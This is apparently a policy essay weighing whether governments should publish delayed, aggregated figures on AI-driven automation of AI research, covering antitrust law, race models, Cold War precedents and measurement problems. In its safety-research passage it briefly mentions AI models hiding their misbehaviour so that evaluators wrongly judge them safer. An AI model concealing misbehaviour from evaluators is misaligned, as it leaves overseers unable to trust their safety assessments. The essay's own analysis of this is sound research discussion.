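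Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* describes the Justice Department's proposed settlement with Agri Stats, which needs a court's approval. Agri Stats could report sales data to competing processors only in aggregated or statistical form. The data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflected production decisions. The company could not rank contributors or use markers showing how many contributed to a figure. It would also have to sell its reports to any interested US buyer, including restaurants and grocery chains.

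A public release of AI figures would easily meet the requirement to include buyers. The official who announced the settlement said it is "a significant red flag" when companies share data with their closest competitors but not with the wider market. A public statistic would be available to both. The ban on showing the number of contributors would be harder to follow, because people already know roughly who the frontier developers are. Anonymity might not satisfy the department either. Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement With Agri Stats And Recent Speech Signal Heightened Scrutiny* reports that the department has concerns even about anonymized benchmarks if they are recent, detailed or traceable to a company.

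### Publication by a government

A government release raises a different legal question because the companies need not agree on anything. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, said in a speech on pricing software that the main issue was whether competitors had an agreement. If a law orders each developer to report to an agency, and the agency alone decides what to publish, each developer is obeying the law separately. The developers would face much less antitrust risk than if they had set up the exchange themselves. This is an inference from how the law treats private exchanges, because a limited search found no ruling or guidance on such a scheme.

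In the Danish case, Albaek and colleagues thought the concrete producers' trade association had not published the prices itself because producers would have had an incentive to misreport them and the competition authority would probably have objected. The authority could collect reliable prices and publish them legally, which the economists think is how it helped producers compete less. Antitrust law may not apply to a government's own statistics, but they can have the same economic effect as figures published by an industry. A publisher of AI figures would therefore do well to follow something like the old safety-zone conditions, even if no law required it.

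The antitrust risk also depends on whether reporting is compulsory. If developers volunteered their figures, or pooled them through an industry body before the government saw them, the arrangement would look more like a private exchange between competitors. IFP's preference for voluntary sharing through industry bodies therefore carries more risk than a legal duty to report, though releasing the figures publicly would reduce that risk. Even under a government scheme, each developer should decide separately whether to let the agency publish a total that might reveal its own figures, and the agency should run any meeting to settle shared definitions, so that rivals have no chance to discuss their plans.

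Companies that wanted to pool figures privately could ask the government first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on a more drastic kind of cooperation, in which AI companies agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common view was that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption but that agency guidance would help. Several experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could cover a narrow plan to combine a few old figures.

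An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. Companies would not need such an exemption to report figures to a government, since reporting involves no agreement to limit anything.

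## Would published figures slow or intensify races?

Most of the harms discussed so far fall on the companies. A published figure would also affect everyone else if it changed how much caution developers and governments give up to be first. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races to study what happens when competitors learn more about one another. In one of the best-known models, more information usually makes a disaster more likely.

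### A model in which information adds danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

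A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

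$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, stronger teams can afford to be more careful, and safety rises in proportion to capability:

$$s = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up would have to set its own below *s* − Δ to overtake. It would then expect a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up does better by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, while one with a margin of 1 or more takes no risk.

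The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

Frontier developers know a fair amount about their own capabilities, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a close contest between the top two teams is enough to make the leader take large risks, however strong both are. With five teams and μ = 5, publication more than doubles the risk.

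The second row is an exception. When enmity is low and skill gives little advantage, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is safer still.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race happens once, the highest score always wins, only the winner's precautions matter, and the teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, but acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust agreements require.

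### Luck and hostility

In a real race a slightly weaker competitor might get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. If a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

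where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20.

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut corners to win if they discover a narrow one. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6 and safer when *m* was below 6. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even closely matched states that know each other's strength become careful.

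Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect quick and certain progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the US and British governments were much more certain. American spending rose sharply, and the Manhattan Project later carried out its first test even though some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere.

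Frontier AI has features of both periods. IFP describes exponential growth in software engineering ability, which suggests that effort produces progress fairly reliably, but it is much less sure how far automated research will speed up AI development. The model therefore doesn't show whether disclosure would be safer now.

A wide gap may not calm very hostile competitors. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize related work by Stafford's group in which a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. A figure showing the United States far ahead might therefore reassure a friendly laggard but alarm a hostile one.

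### What an average reveals

In both race models, competitors learn about particular rivals, which they can't do directly from an industry average. Suppose AI systems lead 50% of the research at each of five developers in one industry, while in another they lead 90% at one developer and 40% at each of the other four. The mean is 50% in both. If the extent of automation reflected capability, the first industry would be very dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model and the second much safer, but nobody could tell from the published mean which industry they were in.

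The developer at 90% could subtract its own figure, but it would learn only that the others average 40%. Publishing the range would reveal much more. If the range were 48% to 52%, all five would learn that they were nearly level, and in the model that information makes the leader cut its precautions. The publisher could avoid this by releasing only the mean, but the public would then not know whether one company was far ahead.

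An average still shows how fast the field is moving, which could affect a race. If an official figure showed that automated research was reliably speeding up progress, developers and governments might conclude that the race had become more decisive. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so an average could add risk without revealing who leads. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may increase risk, so a low official figure could reduce risk by correcting that hype.

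The kind of information a figure contains also matters. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) worries most about openness with source code and scientific ideas, because it removes differences between developers and so makes the race closer. If the final work on controlling a system took six months, a developer with only a small lead might lose it to a less careful one by pausing to do that work. It also couldn't accept a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower.

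An industry average contains no code or methods, so publishing it would do little to close the gap between competitors. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it redacted METR's report.

Bostrom finds that openness about capabilities and expected progress has a "mixed effect". It could worsen a race, but it would also help societies prepare, and better forecasts could lead to more investment in safety where it was most needed. Openness would also help a government see when to intervene, including by nationalizing the leading projects. Delayed aggregates would give the public some of this foresight.

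Bostrom is more positive about openness on safety techniques, risks and goals. Findings about the causes of incidents are closest to this category, and they might also help rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could build superintelligence. It leaves uncertainty about the gap between them to future work, but it conjectures that the case for a moratorium depends on how much harm each state believes AI that escapes human goals would do, and on what each knows about the other's beliefs. If both governments accepted the same incident findings, each would have some reason to expect the other to be careful.

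### Information needed for a joint slowdown

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If developers want to slow down but don't trust one another, information could help them do so.

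*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. Disaster would end both companies' profits. Each company can race at full speed or match the pace of safety research, and can change its speed in response to its rival.

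In one version, a company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its internal model. The companies also earn profits from a model only once they deploy it. How the lag matters depends on the level of risk:

- If the risk is low, the companies can't sustain joint pacing at any lag.
- At intermediate risk, they can pace together if the lag is short enough. Each holds back because its rival would notice a breach and start racing.
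- If the risk is high enough, joint pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a company that wouldn't be caught for a long time.

The companies could still end up racing however long the lag is, because neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race anyway.

A delay can make cheating worthwhile when the risk is intermediate. In an example that uses settings from one of the paper's illustrations and assumes a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, a company that keeps pacing gets a payoff of 0.400. If it races instead, it gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately and 0.417 if its rival never notices. Racing gives the higher payoff once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of the model's time. These units don't correspond to months or years, so the model can't be used to tell whether a six-month lag would be too long.

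Even a prompt industry total would be a poor way to detect cheating. Suppose five developers agree to use 12 units of compute each for automated research, and one secretly uses 20. The total rises from 60 to 68. If the publisher rounds to the nearest 20 to protect the companies, the published figure stays at 60 and nobody notices. If it publishes the exact total, the four honest developers learn that someone broke the agreement, but not who. With a publication lag, they would also have to decide whether to start racing in response to a breach that might already be over.

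Delaying, aggregating and anonymizing the figures to protect companies' data therefore makes them less useful for mutual restraint. The confidential reports would be more useful, because a government could see which developer had exceeded the limit and act against that developer without starting a wider race. The developers would need to trust the government to do so.

More transparency doesn't always help either. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can't restart once they stop, and that find out after a random delay whether a rival has stopped. If the delay tends to be very long, both may race forever, because if one stopped, the other wouldn't respond in time. If it tends to be short, both eventually stop, but each would rather wait for the other to stop first.

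They then suppose that each company suspects its rival might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can at first make matters worse. A company that would have stopped immediately now loses little by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped, so it waits. Still more transparency restores the immediate stop. Delayed aggregates might fall in this middle range of transparency, with enough information to make waiting attractive but too little to confirm that any particular rival has stopped. But the model has only two companies, and a real developer can resume work after a pause.

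### The missile gap and Sputnik

Overestimates of Soviet missile strength intensified the Cold War arms race. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built its own missiles in response to this supposed Soviet lead, which became known as the missile gap. By 1961 better intelligence had shown that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with 40 in the United States.

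Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. Khrushchev had tried to make the United States give up by appearing far ahead. He didn't prove his claim, so American officials were left with their fears about where they stood.

The United States kept building missiles after it learned that it had overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, about 25 times as many as when it discovered the mistake. It may have had other reasons to continue, including military plans that didn't depend on the Soviet total. But the sequence suggests that accurate figures are more likely to slow a race if they arrive before governments commit to a large programme. A statistic on AI research published a year late could correct a mistaken belief after companies had already ordered the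 chips.

The Soviet launch of Sputnik, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, shows how an accurate signal can start a race. Each country already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority, but after the launch he made the delayed Vanguard project a priority again. An American test failed in December, and the first US satellite reached orbit in January 1958. From 1964 to 1966 the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA.

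Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the launch of Sputnik as a case of public knowledge intensifying a close race. A published average of AI developers' figures would be less dramatic than a satellite in the news, and it wouldn't single out one rival's success. American officials had known about the Soviet satellite programme for some time and had not hurried in response, so the visible achievement may have mattered more than the information itself. A new AI model that outperformed all others would probably cause a stronger reaction than a rise in an official index.

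The effect of a figure may therefore depend on what people believed beforehand. An accurate figure should calm people who overestimate the pace of AI research and alarm those who underestimate it. A publisher can't choose which effect to produce without giving up its impartiality. Alarm might also speed up a race more than reassurance slows it down. Spending rose after Sputnik, but the missile programme kept growing after the reassuring news of 1961, perhaps because large programmes are easier to start than to stop.

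The two episodes are weak evidence for a general rule, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model and both involve the same two governments in the same years. Sputnik probably also made Khrushchev's missile claims easier to believe, since a rocket that could launch a satellite could carry a warhead a long way. South Africa built several nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to develop their own, which suggests that secrecy does not always feed fear.

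### Warhead totals under New START

The United States and Russia later made some totals for their nuclear weapons public and shared the details privately. Their New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year the two governments exchanged detailed data on the types and locations of their weapons. The public received only a few totals for each country, including its deployed warheads and launchers.

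The two sides could check these numbers because they notified each other of changes and could inspect each other's bases. They also agreed on counting rules, which sometimes departed from the literal number of weapons. For example, each bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry several. Readers could follow the totals from one release to the next because both countries used the same rules.

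Under New START, each country told its rival more than it told the public. But under delayed aggregate release, AI developers would tell their own government more than they told the public, and a foreign government would see only what the public saw. Foreign governments would therefore lack the kind of private exchange that made the treaty's totals believable to the other side.

The totals published under New START combined weapons at many bases but showed how many each rival had. The United States and Russia accepted this because the treaty was meant to prove that each was keeping to its limits. An industry total that hid each developer's position couldn't serve that purpose.

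Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and the regular exchange of data broke down. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor ready.

The treaty shows that rivals can publish totals for more than a decade without giving the public the details. It is unclear whether publication restrained them, since they were also under binding limits. The arrangement ended when relations between the two governments collapsed, which is when reliable information would have been especially useful. A scheme for AI that depended on cooperation with China would have the same weakness, but a domestic law could require US figures to be published whatever China did.

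### The pacing letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

IFP breaks the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace development is a good response. Industry figures would mainly help test the first claim. According to IFP, statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic put full automation in 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI systems doing over 99% of research tasks by 2032. A yearly official figure would help show which date was more realistic. It would be of little use in judging whether automation was dangerous, and even less in judging whether slowing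 down would work.

Suppose an official release reported that AI systems led 60% of research across the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. The letter's signatories could cite the figure as evidence that time was short, and the board of a lagging developer could take it as proof that buying more compute for research agents was worthwhile. A US official might use it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from catching up.

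IFP's own report shows how the same evidence can support both caution and competition. It recommends guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, along with seven ways to extend the US lead over other countries, from stronger export controls to more electricity for data centres. IFP argues that a lead would provide time and leverage to manage the risks. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader with a wide margin can be careful and still stay ahead. But capabilities in the model are fixed, whereas a real government that is behind can respond by investing more.

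A publisher could make readers less likely to treat automation figures as a reason to race by releasing them with figures on oversight. If the same table showed that automation had doubled and that a larger share of AI-written code had serious defects, readers would find it harder to see automation as simple progress, although an executive afraid of falling behind might still invest in it.

The figures would also be of limited use for pacing as IFP understands it. IFP considers the term "pacing" vague and proposes to define it by thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety work or to applications for customers. An average can't show that a particular company has crossed a threshold, but it could help voters and legislators judge whether the thresholds were set at roughly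 the right level.

### What a US figure would tell China

If only the United States published figures, China would learn about its rival's industry while revealing nothing comparable about its own. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues model this situation, because they assume that all competitors have the same kind of knowledge, so their results can only suggest possible reactions. If a US figure was close to what Chinese officials knew of their own industry, they might conclude that a small extra effort could win. If it was much higher, they might accept being behind or feel they had to take risks to catch up, depending partly on how hostile they thought the United States was.

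Chinese officials might also not believe the figure. They could suspect the United States of exaggerating its automation to discourage them, as Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles, or of understating it to hide a lead. An American audit might not convince them. IFP recommends research on technology for verifying how AI developers use their hardware, including building a fully verifiable data centre. Such technology might eventually let one country check another's totals without seeing companies' secrets.

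The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss an exchange. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026) reports that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Before the announcement, IFP had recommended using the bilateral dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

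The two governments could start a modest exchange by agreeing on definitions, then publish one or two totals on the same day so that neither had to go first. A single total for both countries would hide nothing from either government, because each could subtract its own figure. They might as well publish a separate total for each country, as New START did, and combine the figures for the companies within it.

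## Would the figures inform public debate?

Researchers, journalists and legislators, as well as competitors, would read the figures. They disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research, whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing, and whether safety work is keeping pace. Industry-wide figures could help with parts of each dispute, but much of the best evidence so far concerns individual companies.

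### How much AI speeds up research

The strongest evidence of a speed-up is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, but had not claimed a doubling.

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. On that basis, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, compared with the 1.9 times METR measured in total.

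Whether the true figure is above or below two matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Chan and colleagues quote the policy's threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR's estimate uses a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, so it doesn't directly show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Other evidence, including the Epoch AI tests that IFP cites, points to slower change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam looks at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time in the company's real work. That length grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected from METR's benchmark results.

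These findings could all be correct. METR studied Anthropic, including models it had not released, and measured performance on tasks with clear answers. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google about everyday work, which is messier. AI systems could be improving very quickly at tasks with clear answers and much more slowly at everyday work.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. The more alarming possibility is that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe this as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

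$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

One paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples about once a year. Each tripling raises the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, by about seven points. The paper puts the return to research at roughly 1, which means research effort must also triple for efficiency to triple again in the same time.

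They roughly estimate that each point on the index has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Seven points would then multiply research effort by about 1.9. That is less than the required tripling, so the rest has to come from more people and more computing power. At about 15% per point, the loop would sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point has been rising. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that the feedback loop is too weak, but thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for progress to sustain its own acceleration, while on Cunningham and colleagues' numbers it would have to be less than twice as strong.

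Data that only the companies have could narrow this gap. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on the share of research spending that pays for running AI systems as researchers. Knowing that share would give outsiders a second way to estimate the gain per point. Older studies suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as giving those AI researchers 15 to 30% more computing power. If running them takes 10% of the research budget, each point raises total research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. The loop would then need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam says. That would require a share of at least half.

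The public can't tell from a growth rate alone how large a quantity is. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

An industry figure for the spending share would therefore be useful even as a range. If a publisher reported 5 to 15%, the second method would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration was still some way off. A range of 40 to 60% would make it a real possibility. Some disagreement would remain, because the older studies may not apply to current models and the method assumes that companies spend their money where it achieves most.

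A survey could add to this at little risk to the companies, because the average answers would reveal almost nothing about any one company's plans. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that extra researchers would achieve little without more compute, automated researchers would probably face the same limit.

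It would be harder to learn from industry figures whether an acceleration will last. AI systems may be good at improving only some parts of model training, and those parts may have little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that already runs at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. Progress there would look like acceleration for a while and then stop.

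METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its view several times during the assessment and is not confident in its conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public can't examine the evidence that matters most for this question.

### Whether safety work keeps pace

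Much less evidence exists on safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because its results are harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, for example, researchers may think it has become safer when it hasn't.

An experiment described by IFP gives some reason for optimism. Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. But the researchers could score the results, which they can't easily do for many safety problems.

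Companies could ask safety staff and other researchers how much AI speeds up their work, and a publisher could release the industry average for each group. The answers would be poor measures of the actual speed-up. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

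Comparing the groups might still be useful if both exaggerate to a similar degree. If safety staff reported a twofold gain and everyone else a sixfold gain, readers would have reason to worry that safety was falling behind. Equal gains wouldn't show that safety was adequate, since a company could speed up both kinds of research and still understand its models poorly.

### What an average hides

Suppose AI has sped up research at four developers by factors of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 4. Readers would think the industry had nearly doubled its pace if they saw the mean, 1.9, but that little had changed if they saw the median, 1.2. Neither figure shows that one developer has sped up far more than the rest.

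Publishing both figures would reveal that one company's factor is much higher than the others. The four factors add up to 7.6, and a median of 1.2 means that the middle two add up to 2.4. The lowest can't be more than 1.2, so the highest must be at least 4. If no company has slowed down, the lowest is at least 1, so the highest can't be more than 4.2. The public would learn the most important fact, but the leading company would lose most of its anonymity, because many readers could guess which one it was.

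As a compromise, the publisher could report only a count, for example that one of the four developers had more than doubled its pace, without saying by how much. Readers would know that a gap existed, but rivals would learn less about its size.

Pooling data across developers can substantially change an estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration in model improvement falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. An average can therefore hide a real leader, although the lead suggested by a single company's figure can come partly from how the evaluator measured it.

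Averages can be just as misleading about whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing, because much of the feedback happens inside each company. Suppose that each point on the capabilities index makes research 5% more productive at three developers and 25% more productive at the fourth. The mean is 10%, which is below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%, even though the fourth developer is above it.

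Separate averages also hide how measures are related within each developer. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their measures together. For instance, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if AI-written work also has more defects. If one developer follows AI recommendations in 80% of major decisions and has a 1% defect rate, while another follows them in 10% and has a 9% defect rate, the averages are 45% and 5%. Swapping the defect rates would leave both averages unchanged, but the developer that relies more on AI would then also have the higher defect rate. To show this, the publisher could report how many developers had seen both figures rise.

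### Warnings that come too late

A numerical example helps explain Chan and colleagues' point about the last task that needs people. Suppose AI systems do their part of a project 100 times faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

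Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does automating the last 1%. But an official chart of the share of work automated would barely change in the second case, and a publisher that rounded its figures to protect companies might hide the change entirely. Real research would fit this pattern less closely, because some tasks run in parallel and experiments need time and compute regardless of who designs them. Even so, the share of work automated becomes a worse guide to speed as it approaches 100%.

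Benchmarks can give earlier notice than measures of past automation, since a model may be able to do a task before a company relies on it. But Chan and colleagues think it is hard to predict actual automation from test scores. Surveys can also fall behind, because once AI systems have taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

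Fear of regulation gives companies a reason to understate automation, but some also have reasons to overstate it. A company that sells AI agents wants customers to believe the agents do serious work, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR carried out its review. These biases might partly cancel out in an average, but five companies are too few to rely on that.

A constant bias would do limited harm. If every developer always reported 10% less than the truth, readers would still see the trend. The greater danger is a company that reports honestly until its figures become alarming and then changes its definitions. Outside checks would be most valuable then, and a publisher should treat a sudden change of method as a reason to examine the company's records.

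### Trust in a figure that readers can't check

Readers of METR's report could see its conclusions but little of the evidence, much as they would with an official aggregate. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* says that deciding how much of the report to believe takes "a lot of guesswork". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

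The report still changed expert opinion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes new predictions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He also complains that people should not have needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Some people evidently gave more weight to METR, an outside evaluator, than to the companies.

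Several features of METR's work may explain this. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the study. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and spent more than 11 weeks on the work. They also reported that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which gives readers less reason to suspect that it found what it wanted to find.

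A government publisher could adopt some of these practices. It could state with each figure how many returns it had checked against company records, how many it had corrected, and how the result would change under another method. Readers could also compare the figure with Epoch AI's tests. If the official series showed a sharp acceleration and the public tests didn't, the publisher should say whether unreleased models explained the difference.

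Journalists would still find it harder to question companies about an average than about METR's report. They could ask Anthropic to respond to a finding about Anthropic, and McCandlish did respond within a day. No company would have to answer for an industry average, and each could claim that another company was responsible for the worrying part.

### Alternatives to an aggregate

IFP recommends that companies voluntarily disclose information about the science of AI, their models' ability to do AI research, their own use of automation, their risk management, and the rules they set for their models' behaviour. It would legally require disclosure only of risks, incidents and those rules.

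Naam used detailed figures from OpenAI and Google to challenge influential forecasts, including some that predict superhuman AI very soon. An industry average would have made it harder to tell whether those forecasts were wrong for every company or only for some. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not released figures of the same detail and quality. Under a voluntary system, the debate depends on which companies take part, and the company furthest ahead might publish the least.

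Publishing internal benchmark scores on fixed dates would make it harder for a company to hide a lead. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra wants companies to "release their highest internal benchmark score at some calendar time cadence", such as every three months. If companies announce scores only when they release a model, a leading company can sell models only slightly better than its rivals' while using much stronger ones for its own research.

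If even benchmark scores were too sensitive to publish by company name, a publisher could release the highest score in the industry, which, unlike an average, would show how far the leader had got. But a score measures only how a model performs on a test. Cotra thinks that benchmarks tend to exaggerate how well models do real work, and that they stop being useful once models reach the top score. She also wants to know what share of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI systems, because people have little part in writing or checking those changes.

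Cotra suggests that companies could report to a third party that publishes an anonymized industry total, but she doubts this would keep the companies' identities hidden, because there are so few companies.

Evaluators who work inside a company can ask why a number has changed, as METR did when it ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has since committed, separately from METR's study, to embedding outside evaluators in the company. IFP also proposes letting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation place its own staff in frontier companies. However, the public would depend on what the evaluators could publish, and METR's redactions show that this may be only a small part of the evidence.

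Some statistics agencies let approved researchers analyse company-level records in a secure setting, where staff check the results for confidential information before releasing them. Researchers with similar access to AI developers' records could test whether developers that spent more on automated research later made faster progress. They could also calculate the strength of the feedback loop separately for each company, so that an average wouldn't hide a company above the threshold.

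The small number of developers would limit this approach as well. Five companies reporting quarterly for two years would provide only 40 observations, too few to separate the effect of automation from most other changes. The staff checking the results might also have to block a finding that depended on one company. They could still allow a broad conclusion, such as that at least one developer's loop appeared to be self-sustaining. Other approved researchers could then repeat the analysis to check it.

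| Approach | Would it show that one company had pulled away? | Could outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed industry averages | Not without a range, count or second statistic | Only roughly, against public tests | Late and easy to misread |
| Voluntary figures from named companies | Yes, if that company takes part | In part, if the data are detailed | Companies choose what to publish |
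| Highest internal benchmark scores on fixed dates | Yes, if one company's scores are far ahead | In part, once the model is public | Says little about how research is done |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they work at several companies and can publish | Not without the underlying evidence | Companies may redact the most useful parts |
| Controlled access for researchers | Yes, to the researchers | By other approved researchers | Results may be too revealing to release |

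### Combining the approaches

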